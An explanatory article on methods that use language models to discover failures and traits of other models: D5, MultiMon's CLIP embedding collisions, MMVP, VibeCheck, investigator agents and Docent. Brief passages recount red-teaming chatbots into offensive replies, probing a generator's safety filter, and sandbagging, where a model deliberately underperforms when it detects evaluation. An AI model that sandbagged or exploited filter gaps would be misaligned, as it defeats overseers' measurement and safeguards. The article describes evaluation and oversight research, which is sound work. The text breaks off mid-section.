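# Using language models to find the failures and behavioral traits of other models

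## What these tools look for, and which question each one answers

Researchers can use language models to find out how other AI models fail and habitually behave. They give a language model a large batch of material from the system under study (prompts, answers, logs of its work) and prompt it to describe any patterns in plain language. The description might show that an image generator ignores the difference between "a few" and "many", or that one chatbot writes more warmly than another. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their collaborators have built several such tools since 2023. Much of the later work comes from Transluce, a nonprofit lab that shares authors with the Berkeley work.

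### Discovering a behavior and measuring one

Developers mostly judge AI models by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark covers only what its makers thought of. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) notes that image generators still fail routinely after release despite extensive testing, partly because evaluators struggle to anticipate every failure. Chatbots have the same problem. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after hostile users provoked it into sending offensive tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft wrote that it had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

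Evaluations also miss harmless habits. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) points out that most evaluations score correctness, and that the broader ones start from qualities chosen beforehand, such as clarity or conciseness. If users prefer one model for some other reason, the scores will not reveal it.

To measure a behavior, an evaluator names it and gets back a number. Discovery starts without the name. That makes discovery awkward to grade, a problem that Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, had to solve for a system they called D5. A user gives D5 two large collections of text and a goal, and D5 returns sentences about how the collections differ. Their running example is a pair of collections in which patients describe how they felt after taking drug A or drug B. The goal is to compare side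 effects, and a possible discovery is that drug A's patients more often mention feelings of paranoia. Nobody can write the correct answer in advance, because the point is to learn something unknown. Once a candidate sentence exists, though, people can check it:

V(h) = (average of T(h, x) over collection A) − (average of T(h, x) over collection B)

Here h is the candidate description, x is a single text, and T(h, x) measures, from 0 to 1, how certain readers are that h is true of x. If 30% of the reports on drug A clearly mentioned paranoia and 10% of those on drug B did, V would be 0.2.

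A discovery can have a high V and still be irrelevant to the goal. If the goal is to learn how the style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones, "achieves higher scores" separates the two groups perfectly but is useless because it doesn't describe style. Zhong and colleagues therefore also had evaluators rate each discovery's relevance to the goal. A high V also doesn't establish a cause. If patients who take drug A are more paranoid, doctors may be giving the drug to patients who were already more prone to paranoia.

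### The vocabulary

The *target model* is the model whose behavior a researcher is investigating. An *investigator model* searches for inputs that make the target show a given behavior, and researchers call that search *elicitation*. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, as the target in most of its experiments. For example, a good prompt for making Llama write "over the lazy dog" is "The quick brown fox jumps".

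A *judge model* decides whether an output shows a behavior, or which of two outputs shows more of it. Yes-or-no decisions require a *rubric*, a written criterion. One rubric from Li and colleagues pairs the question "Why do veins appear blue?" with the answer "due to deoxygenated blood", and the judge estimates whether the target's reply gives that answer. When comparing outputs, the judge needs a *trait*, an axis along which two models' answers differ, which Dunlap and colleagues call a "vibe". If the trait is formal to friendly, for example, the judge picks the friendlier of two replies to the same question.

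The remaining terms come from work on images. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent a text or an image. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, and it equals 1 when the directions are the same. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced *CLIP*, an OpenAI model that embeds texts and images in one shared space. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N matching pairs and raises their cosine similarity while lowering that of the N² − N wrong pairings, of which there are more than a billion at CLIP's batch size of 32,768. After training, a photograph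 of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" have similar embeddings.

Many image generators encode their prompts with CLIP. If CLIP gives two sentences nearly the same embedding, the generator tends to draw nearly the same picture for both. Tong and colleagues count each such pair, like "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups", as one *individual failure*. They use *erroneous agreement* to mean that a system treats two inputs with different meanings as the same, so at least one output must be wrong. A *systematic failure* is a pattern described well enough to produce new individual failures, for instance "models fail to distinguish between quantifiers like 'few', 'some' or 'many'". *Transfer* means that a failure found in CLIP reappears in a commercial image generator.

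### Gather, describe, test

The tools mostly work in the same three steps. They gather candidate cases, have a language model describe what the cases have in common, and then test the description on cases the language model has not seen. MultiMon, Tong and colleagues' system, collects pairs of sentences whose embeddings collide, asks a language model to sort them into systematic failures, and has it write new pairs to see whether those collide too. VibeCheck has a language model propose traits from a sample of paired answers, and judge models then score each trait on other pairs. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes a similar process using Docent, its tool for reading the logs of AI agents, to learn why one coding model scored below its predecessor. In under an hour, the team compared each model's failed runs with the other's successful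 runs on the same tasks, looked for differences that recurred across tasks, and checked the resulting hypothesis by counting.

The third step matters because the model that writes the description has usually read very little. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) could fit only five texts from each of two groups into a prompt for GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, so they had it propose 60 descriptions from different samples. A second model ranked the proposals by how well each held up on 400 random pairs of texts. They tested systems on 54 collections that people had already described, and counted a success when any of a system's top five descriptions came close to the human one. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with no special training and no checker succeeded on 4 of the 54. A checker can only choose among the descriptions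 it receives, but adding one raised the successes to 17. Further training of the proposer raised them to 33, and a much larger proposer reached 41.

D5 guards against a related error, mistaking a quirk of one sample for a finding. It draws its hypotheses from one half of each collection, and evaluators validate them on the other half. Neither safeguard covers mistakes in the analysis itself. Transluce's Docent team warns in *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) that coding agents may parse data wrongly or cherry-pick examples, and that the final output will look no different.

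Investigator models fit the three steps less neatly because a person first describes the behavior, and the investigator then searches for cases of it. Li and colleagues ran the target on ordinary prompts and recorded its responses, then trained the investigator to generate a prompt that would produce a given response. The test is whether the target does what the person specified when given the new prompt.

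| Procedure | Question it answers | Access it needs | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining colliding embeddings (MultiMon) | Which inputs with different meanings does the system treat as the same? | Embeddings from the model that encodes the system's inputs, and a collection of sentences | Systematic failures in words, with new pairs of prompts that show them | Comparing every pair of sentences, then looking at images by hand to confirm |
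| Comparing two models' answers (VibeCheck) | How do the two models' answers differ, and which differences predict what users prefer? | Paired outputs to the same prompts; preference labels for the second half of the question | A list of traits with scores | Judge models reading every pair again for every trait |
| Reading large sets of transcripts (Docent) | What did the models do across many runs, and why did some runs fail? | Transcripts, with details such as the task and the score | An explanation of the pattern, with counts | Model calls on long logs, and a person's time to check the analysis |
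| Training an investigator model | Can this model be brought to show this behavior, and by which inputs? | Queries to the target, and token probabilities | Prompts that elicit the behavior | Training the investigator |

Token probabilities are the chances that the target assigns to each possible next piece of text. Li and colleagues need them when the wanted response is an exact string, because their training rewards a prompt according to how probable it makes that string. This gives far more information than a yes or no. A company that sells access to a model may not reveal these probabilities. Paired outputs are much easier to get, since anyone who can ask two models the same questions can collect them. Mining embeddings saves compute because the search never runs the image generator, but the system must pass its inputs through an embedding model that the researcher can run.

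### Where the ideas came from

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University used one language model to test another. The first model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters replied, and a classifier flagged the offensive replies. Before any training for this task, the first model wrote half a million questions, which drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward it for drawing offensive replies. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but it kept exploiting the same weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. Researchers working on investigator models have since had to deal with the same conflict between triggering failures often and searching widely for different kinds.

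The classifier also fixed in advance what counted as a failure, though Perez and colleagues later grouped the failing questions to see what they shared. They acknowledged that a biased question-writer leaves some topics thinly tested and that a flawed classifier can miss whole kinds of failure. They recommended using the method alongside manual testing.

The describing step comes from two papers by Zhong and colleagues. Their 2022 system could find facts that specialists had overlooked. For example, researchers were using a well-known collection of sentences to test whether models can tell subjective from objective writing, and the system correctly identified the two groups as movie reviews and plot summaries. The 2023 paper added the user's goal, which made the candidate descriptions relevant 31% more often on realistic problems. It also collected 675 such problems, 131 of them about machine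 learning, including comparisons of two language models' outputs. VibeCheck makes the same kind of comparison, but between answers to the same prompts.

A separate line of research looked for groups of data on which a classifier does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. These models have learned to rely on the chest drains that doctors typically insert as treatment, so they often err on patients without one. Domino embeds the images in a space shared with text, finds regions where the classifier's errors cluster, and picks words whose embeddings lie near each region. Across 1,235 test settings in which the researchers knew the weak group, Domino found it 36% of the time, 12 percentage points better than earlier methods.

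*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes a related method that looks for a direction in CLIP's embedding space separating a classifier's errors from its successes. Another image model's embeddings worked almost as well, but CLIP puts images and text in the same space, so the direction could also be captioned automatically. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that involves a user. The user marks a few of the vision model's answers as right or wrong, the system retrieves more images like the failures, and GPT-3 suggests where to look next. The groups of images that users found this way had failure rates two to three times higher than groups found by automatically clustering errors.

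These searches need a labeled dataset or a person to identify which of a model's answers are wrong. Open-ended systems seldom have a set of correct answers to check against; nobody has a list of correct pictures for every possible prompt, for example. Erroneous agreement, where two outputs should differ but don't, is evidence of an error even when nobody knows what either output should have looked like.

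### Who did the work

The two papers by Zhong and colleagues, the MultiMon paper, and VibeCheck all came entirely from Berkeley. The 2025 paper on investigator models has three authors from Stanford, including Xiang Lisa Li; Neil Chowdhury and Sarah Schwettmann, who listed both MIT and Transluce; Daniel Johnson from Transluce; and Jacob Steinhardt from both Transluce and Berkeley. Steinhardt co-wrote all five papers, which partly explains why the tools resemble one another. Docent is Transluce's own tool.

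By November 2026, Transluce's *Research* page listed 29 items, the earliest from October 2024. Most were evaluations, investigations of incidents involving AI agents, or work on training models to oversee other models. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a single model to take a question about another model, turn it into a criterion that a program can check, and produce data that meets the criterion. One example is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it can. The program would run the target model on the same tasks with and without a sign that it is being evaluated, have a judge model rate the replies from 0 to 10, and look for sets of tasks where the average rating falls by more than 1.5 points when the sign is present.

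Transluce accepts money from people who work at the companies whose models it studies. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The companies themselves contributed no revenue that year. The policy bars funding that would give a funder editorial control and requires Transluce to disclose any evaluation a developer pays for. As of the policy's last update, no developer had paid for one.

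## Finding failures of image generators and vision models from colliding embeddings

MultiMon is the oldest of the four procedures. It also depends least on knowing what a good output looks like, because it uses erroneous agreement.

### How agreement reveals an error

The reasoning behind erroneous agreement holds whatever the shared picture shows. Let A(x) be the set of acceptable pictures for prompt x. If A(x₁) and A(x₂) have no picture in common, as with "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books", a system that returns the same picture for both prompts fails on at least one of them, though we can't tell which from the agreement alone. Prompts can differ in meaning and still share an acceptable picture. For example, a picture of a full shelf suits both "a shelf with books" and "a shelf with many books". Tong and colleagues point out that "a wind turbine at rest" and "a wind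 turbine in motion" might look identical in a still image, though not in a video.

MultiMon looks for sentences with nearly identical CLIP embeddings instead of comparing finished pictures. In most image generators of 2023, the decoder, which draws the picture, received only the text encoder's vectors and not the words, so it had very little basis for drawing different pictures from nearly identical vectors. Running the decoder is also slow. Some of the systems Tong and colleagues tested needed more than a minute per output. One of their collections holds 616,767 sentences, and drawing one picture for each would have taken a single machine about 428 days at a minute per picture.

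Because of this shortcut, MultiMon can only find errors that begin with a collision. If a prompt has a distinct embedding but the decoder still draws a hand with six fingers, comparing prompts won't reveal the error. MultiMon also misses cases where a generator gets two prompts wrong in different ways.

Finding errors of that kind requires a person or a model to judge outputs. *FineGRAIN* (2025) sorts user complaints about image generators into 27 specific failure modes, with 25 to 30 handwritten prompts for each and a human label on every image. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) automates the judging for models that answer questions about pictures. One model learns to ask questions that the target gets wrong, and another model checks the answers. This method found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best competing method. Such a search can find errors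 that involve no collision, but the reliability of its findings depends on the checker's accuracy.

### From captions to named failures

MultiMon's search begins with a large collection of ordinary sentences. Tong and colleagues used two: MS-COCO Captions, which describe photographs, and SNLI, a set of short sentences that researchers use to test whether one statement follows from another. For every pair of sentences, MultiMon calculates two cosine similarities. One uses CLIP's embeddings. The other uses embeddings from DistilRoBERTa, a language model with no training on images, and serves as a rough measure of whether the two sentences mean the same thing. MultiMon then keeps

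the 150 pairs with the highest cos(CLIP(x₁), CLIP(x₂)), among all pairs with cos(R(x₁), R(x₂)) < 0.7

where R(x) is DistilRoBERTa's embedding of sentence x. The similarities in the following table are made up, and show only how the two filters work together.

| Pair | CLIP similarity (illustrative) | DistilRoBERTa similarity (illustrative) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a shelf with a few books" / "a shelf with many books" | 0.95 | 0.64 | Kept: CLIP nearly merges two different meanings |
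| "a nice house" / "a lovely house" | 0.96 | 0.93 | Rejected: the sentences mean the same |
| "a shelf with a few books" / "a dog on a beach" | 0.42 | 0.08 | Ranked far down: no collision |

The pair about books has a CLIP similarity of 0.95, which ranks near the top. Its DistilRoBERTa similarity is 0.64, below the limit of 0.7, so MultiMon treats the two meanings as different and keeps the pair. If the DistilRoBERTa similarity had been 0.75, MultiMon would have discarded a real failure. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that many pairs with different meanings score above 0.7, but they set the limit low to exclude sentences that merely repeat each other.

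The search found enough erroneous agreements that losing some to the filter was acceptable. It returned 2,131,440 from the about 190 billion pairs of MS-COCO sentences, or roughly one pair in 90,000, and 33,922 from SNLI's 157,351 sentences. The filter could still hide a whole kind of failure, though. If DistilRoBERTa is as insensitive to some difference as CLIP is, the filter discards pairs that show the difference as repetitions.

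Tong and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the 150 pairs in a single prompt and told it that an embedding model encodes the two sentences of each pair very similarly. They asked it to describe general types of failure, each specific enough that someone could reliably produce more examples, and to pay attention to differences that matter visually. They ran the prompt three times and pooled the answers, since a language model can produce a different list each time. With their released software, the user has to copy the pairs into the prompt by hand.

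The number 150 comes from how much text fit in the prompt. For MS-COCO, that is one in 14,000 of the available agreements. Because the selection takes the most extreme ones, a pattern that produces many fairly close collisions but few of the very closest could go unnoticed.

In the last step, MultiMon gives GPT-4 one description of a systematic failure at a time, for example that embedding models may fail to distinguish "few", "some" and "many". It asks GPT-4 for 41 new pairs of sentences that a model with this weakness would encode similarly even though they call for different images. A second request brings the total to 82. MultiMon then calculates the CLIP similarity of each pair and counts the pair as successful if the similarity is above 0.88. The success rate of a systematic failure is the share of its 82 pairs that are successful.

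### What MultiMon found in CLIP

Tong and colleagues found 14 systematic failures across the two collections when they used GPT-4 to name the patterns. They found 11 with Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model, and 8 with GPT-3.5.

| Systematic failure (named by GPT-4) | What changes between the two sentences | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | whether something happens or doesn't | 100% |
| Quantifiers | "many" or "few" apples in a bowl | 98.7% |
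| Time | a child opening a present, or about to open it | 96.2% |
| Swapped roles | a man teaching a woman, or the reverse | 91.5% |
| Presence and absence | a landscape with or without a river | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | a cat on top of a car or underneath it | 89.6% |
| Subtle differences | shades of meaning or emotion | 86.6% |
| Numbers | two children playing or four | 72.0% |
| Near-synonyms | words with closely related meanings | 65.9% |
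| Intensity | a light rain or a heavy downpour | 62.5% |
| Identity of the subject | man or woman, adult or child | 62.2% |
| Actions and states | a car driving or parked | 41.5% |
| Attributes | color, size and similar details | 35.3% |
| Homonyms | two senses of one word | 1.2% |

The average is about 71%, and 11 of the 14 are at least 50%, though the paper's introduction gives 12. Near-synonyms should have similar embeddings, and a generator that draws the same picture for both has often done nothing wrong. The entries at the top of the list are more serious because they involve contradictory descriptions, such as a landscape with a river and one without.

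Some of these weaknesses were already known. Earlier benchmarks had shown that CLIP often treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words, which is the failure with swapped roles. GPT-4 could therefore have been repeating what it had read in training. To test this, Tong and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same request without the 150 pairs. It listed only 2 of the 14 failures, homonyms (4.9% success rate) and subtle differences (53.7%), which is good evidence that the pairs supplied most of the content. The test doesn't settle what GPT-4 knew about CLIP, because the standard request mentions only "an embedding model". GPT-4 may have expected the homonym failure more than found it, since it listed homonyms even without the pairs, and they were the only entry that almost never produced a collision.

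The failures found depend on the collection as well as the model. Failures involving time emerged only from MS-COCO, and failures involving numbers only from SNLI. A team with access to the prompts users type would probably find a different set of failures. Tong and colleagues count this as an advantage for companies over attackers, who have to rely on public text.

A success rate depends on both whether the description is true of CLIP and whether the model writing the new pairs followed it. To separate the two, Tong and colleagues gave seven of GPT-4's descriptions to different language models. For quantifiers, 98.7% of GPT-4's own pairs succeeded, compared with 65.8% of Claude's and none of GPT-3.5's. For homonyms, Claude did better than GPT-4, with 51.1% against 1.2%. CLIP was the same throughout, so a low rate alone doesn't refute a description, and rates for different failures are hard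 to compare.

Five failures appeared on all three models' lists. GPT-4's descriptions of those five averaged 80.2%, Claude's 83.3% and GPT-3.5's 69.5%. Claude's list was shorter than GPT-4's, but its descriptions were about as useful.

### Whether the pictures come out wrong

The success rate depends only on how similar two sentences' embeddings are, so a pair can pass the threshold even if a generator draws both sentences correctly. Tong and colleagues therefore also had to look at images, though only a few hundred.

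The researchers took 100 of MultiMon's pairs and 100 from a baseline, which ran the same procedure but started from random pairs of MS-COCO sentences that didn't have to collide. GPT-4 still named patterns in these and wrote new pairs, such as "A woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "A beautiful landscape painting on a wall". For each pair, one of four image generators, chosen at random from Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion, made an image of each sentence. Two of the researchers then labeled all 400 images without being told whether a pair came from MultiMon or the baseline. They saw one image at a time, next to both sentences, and decided whether it matched one sentence, the other, or neither. A pair counted as a failure if they matched at least one of its images to the wrong sentence or to neither.

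By this measure, 80% of MultiMon's pairs failed, compared with 20.5% of the baseline's. The baseline's lower rate shows that the generators did not fail on just any sentence GPT-4 wrote.

The gap needs careful interpretation. The annotators thought that about 9% of MultiMon's pairs described identical images, and choosing the "wrong" sentence for those pairs isn't evidence of a failure. Even if all of them had been counted as failures, subtracting them would leave 71%, more than three times the baseline. The baseline pairs are also easier for the generator. A rough picture is enough to distinguish a woman at an easel from a painting on a wall, but the generator must get one particular detail right to distinguish "few" apples from "many". Annotators might have guessed from this difference which pairs came from MultiMon, even though nobody told them.

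Failures became more common as CLIP similarity rose, which is a better reason to blame the collisions. When Tong and colleagues grouped the labeled pairs by similarity, the failure rate rose roughly steadily, with a jump at 0.88, where about 65% were failures. They therefore used 0.88 as the threshold for the success rate. A success rate of 100% for negation means that all 82 pairs lie in a range where most pairs produce a wrong image, not that all 82 would. The threshold is also specific to these generators, because as long as two embeddings are not identical, another decoder could learn to use the small difference between them.

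There is some dispute about how much information that small difference contains. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a language model to rebuild a caption from the single vector that CLIP assigns to it. With the larger of two CLIP models, it recovered word for word 28.5% of the captions without numbers or negation, 10.4% of captions like "a cat that is not orange", and none like "two cats and four dogs". A text encoder that Kamath and colleagues trained for this purpose raised the figure for the first group to 92.9%, so a single vector has room for the information, but CLIP's vector doesn't hold it in a form that the language model could recover.

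Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, reached a more favorable conclusion about one kind of detail, which color belongs to which object. They first confirmed that CLIP, given an image and two captions with the colors swapped, picked the right caption only 50% to 56% of the time, close to guessing. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of an embedding's entries, to predict the color of a named object. On scenes of simple shapes, the probe was right 100% of the time from CLIP's text embeddings and 96% from its image embeddings, where guessing would give 12%. So although the two captions have similar embeddings, they differ in a consistent way that a linear probe can detect.

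This defense of CLIP has two limits. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained an encoder to recognize colors without tying them to objects, and a probe still reached 85% on its text embeddings, so a probe can succeed on information that an encoder hardly represents. Their study also left out negation and spatial relations, which are among the most reliable failures MultiMon found. For colors, however, there is evidence that generators can use the information that CLIP's embeddings do keep. *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) inserts a linear projection between CLIP and the generator, which improved the match between objects and their attributes at least as much as retraining all of CLIP.

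Image generators also receive more information than MultiMon compares. *TIE* (2026) explains that CLIP gives the Stable Diffusion models one vector for each token (a word or part of a word), whereas MultiMon computes cosine similarity from a single vector for the whole sentence. Two sentences can therefore collide in their sentence vectors but still have different token vectors. A collision is a good reason to suspect a failure, but confirming it requires checking the generated images. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX add a second text encoder to CLIP to reduce such failures, though *ORCA* (2026) reports that they persist across generations of models.

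Tong and colleagues also collected examples from generators of other media. Shap-E, which makes 3D scenes, put eight chairs around a table instead of four. The video generator VideoFusion showed a turning turbine for the prompt "a wind turbine at rest". These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the generators fail.

### Steering the search toward one use

A developer may care about only a small part of what a generator can draw. Tong and colleagues used self-driving cars as their example, and directed MultiMon toward failures relevant to them in two ways.

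One way to focus MultiMon on self-driving is to filter the sentence pairs that GPT-4 reads. GPT-3.5 was asked whether the difference between the sentences in each candidate pair was important for self-driving, and MultiMon kept only the pairs for which it answered yes. GPT-4 then named five systematic failures. Four had success rates above 95%, including confusion between "The car is turning left" and "The car will turn left". The fifth, which concerned details such as whether a pedestrian or a cyclist is crossing the street, had a success rate of 41%.

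The other way keeps the original 14 descriptions and adds a line to the final prompt asking for examples in the context of self-driving. One resulting pair was "Autonomous vehicle approaching a stop sign" and "Autonomous vehicle ignoring a stop sign". Of all the pairs, 74.6% had a CLIP similarity above 0.88, and GPT-3.5, which again judged relevance, rated 95.0% as relevant. The only other check on relevance was the researchers' impression that the examples fitted.

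Adding a line to the prompt also works for subjects absent from the original sentences. Pokémon Go came out after both collections, but MultiMon still wrote pairs about it with a success rate of 66.9% and a relevance of 82.5%. A description such as "ignores negation" can be applied to new subjects, unlike a list of failed prompts.

Given the pairs about driving, the generators produced an image of a car in the wrong lane, a three-dimensional stop sign instead of the requested yield sign, and a video of a car running a red light. Tong and colleagues also used two of the systematic failures to test a commercial generator's safety filter, found gaps in it, and informed the company before publishing.

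### Images that CLIP confuses

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, process each picture with CLIP's image encoder. A small adapter converts the encoder's output for a language model, which writes the answer. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Shengbang Tong, a co-first author of the MultiMon paper, and five other researchers applied erroneous agreement to the image encoder.

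The search again combines a suspect, CLIP, and a reference, DINOv2. DINOv2 is an image model that was trained on pictures without captions and tends to capture more visual detail. The team searched two large image collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 under CLIP and below 0.6 under DINOv2. They call these "CLIP-blind pairs". Two photographs of the same kind of dog, one facing left and the other right, could form such a pair.

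From there, people did more of the work than in MultiMon. The researchers looked at the images, identified the detail CLIP had missed, and wrote simple questions with two possible answers, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" These questions became a benchmark called MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), which has 150 pairs of images and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so random guessing scores 25%.

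Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. The models were scored more strictly, by the share of pairs in which they answered both questions correctly. By that measure, the volunteers would have scored between 91.4% and 95.7%, depending on whether their mistakes fell in the same pairs. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model in late 2023, scored 38.7%, and LLaVA-1.5, an open model built on CLIP, scored 24.7%. Every model the team tested except GPT-4V and Google's Gemini scored below chance.

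A collision would explain scores below chance. A model that can't tell two images apart will tend to give the same answer for both. If the question is the same but the correct answers differ, the model gets one right and one wrong and receives no credit for the pair, whereas random guessing would sometimes get both right.

The team checked whether the question format affected GPT-4V's answers. The model scored 40.3% when they swapped the order of the two options and 37.3% when they labeled the options with numbers instead of letters, both close to its original score. A preference for option "a" is therefore unlikely to explain the failures. These tests don't show whether the problem is in the image encoder, the adapter or the language model.

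To describe the failures in words, *Eyes Wide Shut?* turned to GPT-4, which read the questions and answer options, not the images. It sorted them into nine visual patterns:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- position and relation to other objects
- color and appearance
- structural and physical characteristics
- text
- viewpoint and perspective

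Because GPT-4 worked from the questions, the patterns partly reflect what the researchers noticed when writing those questions. In MultiMon, GPT-4 worked directly from the colliding inputs.

Others soon adopted the method. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) selects image pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.9 and a DINOv2 similarity of at most 0.55, then keeps the 200 with the highest CLIP similarity. People write questions about these pairs to produce 800 initial test cases.

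### Is the image encoder to blame?

*Eyes Wide Shut?* argues that vision-language models inherit these weaknesses from CLIP. It offers three pieces of evidence, some stronger than others.

They first tested whether larger or better-trained versions of CLIP have the same problem. For each of the nine patterns, they assembled 15 pairs of images with short descriptions, and a model had to match both images to the right texts. OpenAI's original CLIP correctly matched 19.3% of the pairs. The best of the ten models, with more than twice as many parameters, matched 39.3%, and a model with about five billion parameters, over eleven times the original's size, matched 33.3%. Scores clearly improved on only two patterns, "color and appearance" and "state and condition". No model exceeded 26.7% on orientation. With 15 pairs per pattern, a single pair changes a pattern's score by almost 7 points, so small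 differences between models mean little, but the low scores across the board are more convincing.

The team then compared CLIP with the vision-language models on each pattern, and the models tended to do badly where CLIP did. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP. It was similarly high for Google's Bard (0.79) and Gemini (0.72), whose inner workings are not public, but only 0.31 for GPT-4V. Each correlation was calculated from nine points, one for each pattern. The correlations would also arise if some patterns, such as orientation, were harder for every model, whatever its encoder.

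Changing the encoder is a more direct test. The team replaced part of CLIP's features with DINOv2's in LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5. When DINOv2 supplied three quarters of the mixture, LLaVA's MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Giving the language model both sets of features side by side raised MMVP to 16.7% without that loss. The gain was smaller for LLaVA-1.5, from 24.7% to 28.0%, or five more pairs out of 150. The benchmark is biased toward DINOv2 because it consists of images that DINOv2 can tell apart. But LLaVA-1.5 also rose to 27.3% with MAE, an image model that wasn't used to select the pairs, so the bias doesn't explain the whole gain.

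*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) questions the conclusion that CLIP's encoder loses the detail. It compares CLIP with three vision-language models that use the same image encoder, with its weights frozen during training. In one test, a model must tell whether one object is to the left or right of another, and a pair of images counts as correct only if the model matches both correctly. CLIP got 1.9% of the pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2%. On MMVP, CLIP scored 14.0% and the other three scored between 30.7% and 50.0%. These MMVP figures come from a different scoring method than the 24.7% above, so they aren't comparable with it. The three models could not have answered correctly if the encoder had discarded the information.

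The explanation is that the similarity score and LLaVA-1.5 use different outputs of CLIP's image encoder. The encoder produces a summary vector for the whole picture and 576 vectors for small patches of it. The cosine similarity between two images is computed from only the summary vectors, while LLaVA-1.5 takes the patch vectors as input. When Li, Koh and Du retrained LLaVA-1.5 with the summary vector alone, it scored 8.7% on the left-or-right test, compared with 68.9% for a similar version that used patches. The images in a CLIP-blind pair therefore do collide, but in a vector that LLaVA-1.5 doesn't use.

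Their experiments cover one version of CLIP and three models built on it, and the failures on MMVP remain. LLaVA-1.5 got only 36.0% of the pairs right even with the patches available. Colliding summaries did lead the researchers to questions that vision-language models of the time answered badly, but a developer who wanted to repair those models would have to look at both the encoder and how the models use the patches.

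## Describing how two models' answers differ

MultiMon finds inputs that should produce different outputs but don't. Two chatbots' answers to the same question, by contrast, nearly always differ, and both may be acceptable. A researcher wants to know which differences recur across prompts and which of those matter to users. VibeCheck, which Dunlap and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, searches for such differences in pairs of answers, one from model A and one from model B.

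### How VibeCheck proposes and scores traits

In most of the experiments, a round begins with 20 pairs of answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads them in batches of five and proposes traits, describing what makes an answer low or high on each. Under its instructions, each trait should be one that a person could reliably apply to any new pair. GPT-4o then merges similar traits and removes vague ones. The instructions give "complexity", from simple to intricate, as an example of a good trait and "content quality" as a bad one, because it's unclear what high quality means.

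Two cheaper judge models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, score a larger set of pairs on each trait. A pair scores 1 if model A's answer is higher on the trait, −1 if model B's is higher, and 0 if they are equal or the trait doesn't apply, as with coding style when neither answer contains code. Judge models can favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, so each judge scores every pair twice, with the order swapped. If a judge's choice changes with the order, VibeCheck records a 0 for that judge. VibeCheck averages the two judges' scores and rounds halves away from zero, so a pair scores 1 if one judge picks model A and the other's score is 0, but 0 if the judges pick opposite answers.

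VibeCheck next drops traits on which the judges agree too little and traits that hardly separate the models. It fits a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the scores on the remaining traits, to predict which answer came from which model. The next round uses the pairs that the regression gets wrong, because the current traits don't explain them. GPT-4o reads some of these pairs along with the existing list and looks for traits the list doesn't cover. Even if the list already has "enthusiasm", a finer trait such as "use of exclamation points" could still help. Dunlap and colleagues usually ran three rounds, and found that after three to five, new traits no longer reduced the errors much.

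### Four measures of a useful trait

The *separability score* of a trait is its average score over all n pairs:

separability = (score of pair 1 + score of pair 2 + … + score of pair n) / n

Suppose the trait is friendliness and there are ten pairs. Model A's answer is friendlier in six, model B's is friendlier in two, and two are ties. The separability is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. A negative score would mean that model B is usually friendlier, so how well a trait separates the models depends on the score's absolute value. VibeCheck discards traits for which this value is below 0.05. In the largest experiment, which has 839 pairs, a trait passes if one model ranks higher in at least about 42 more pairs than the other does.

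*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

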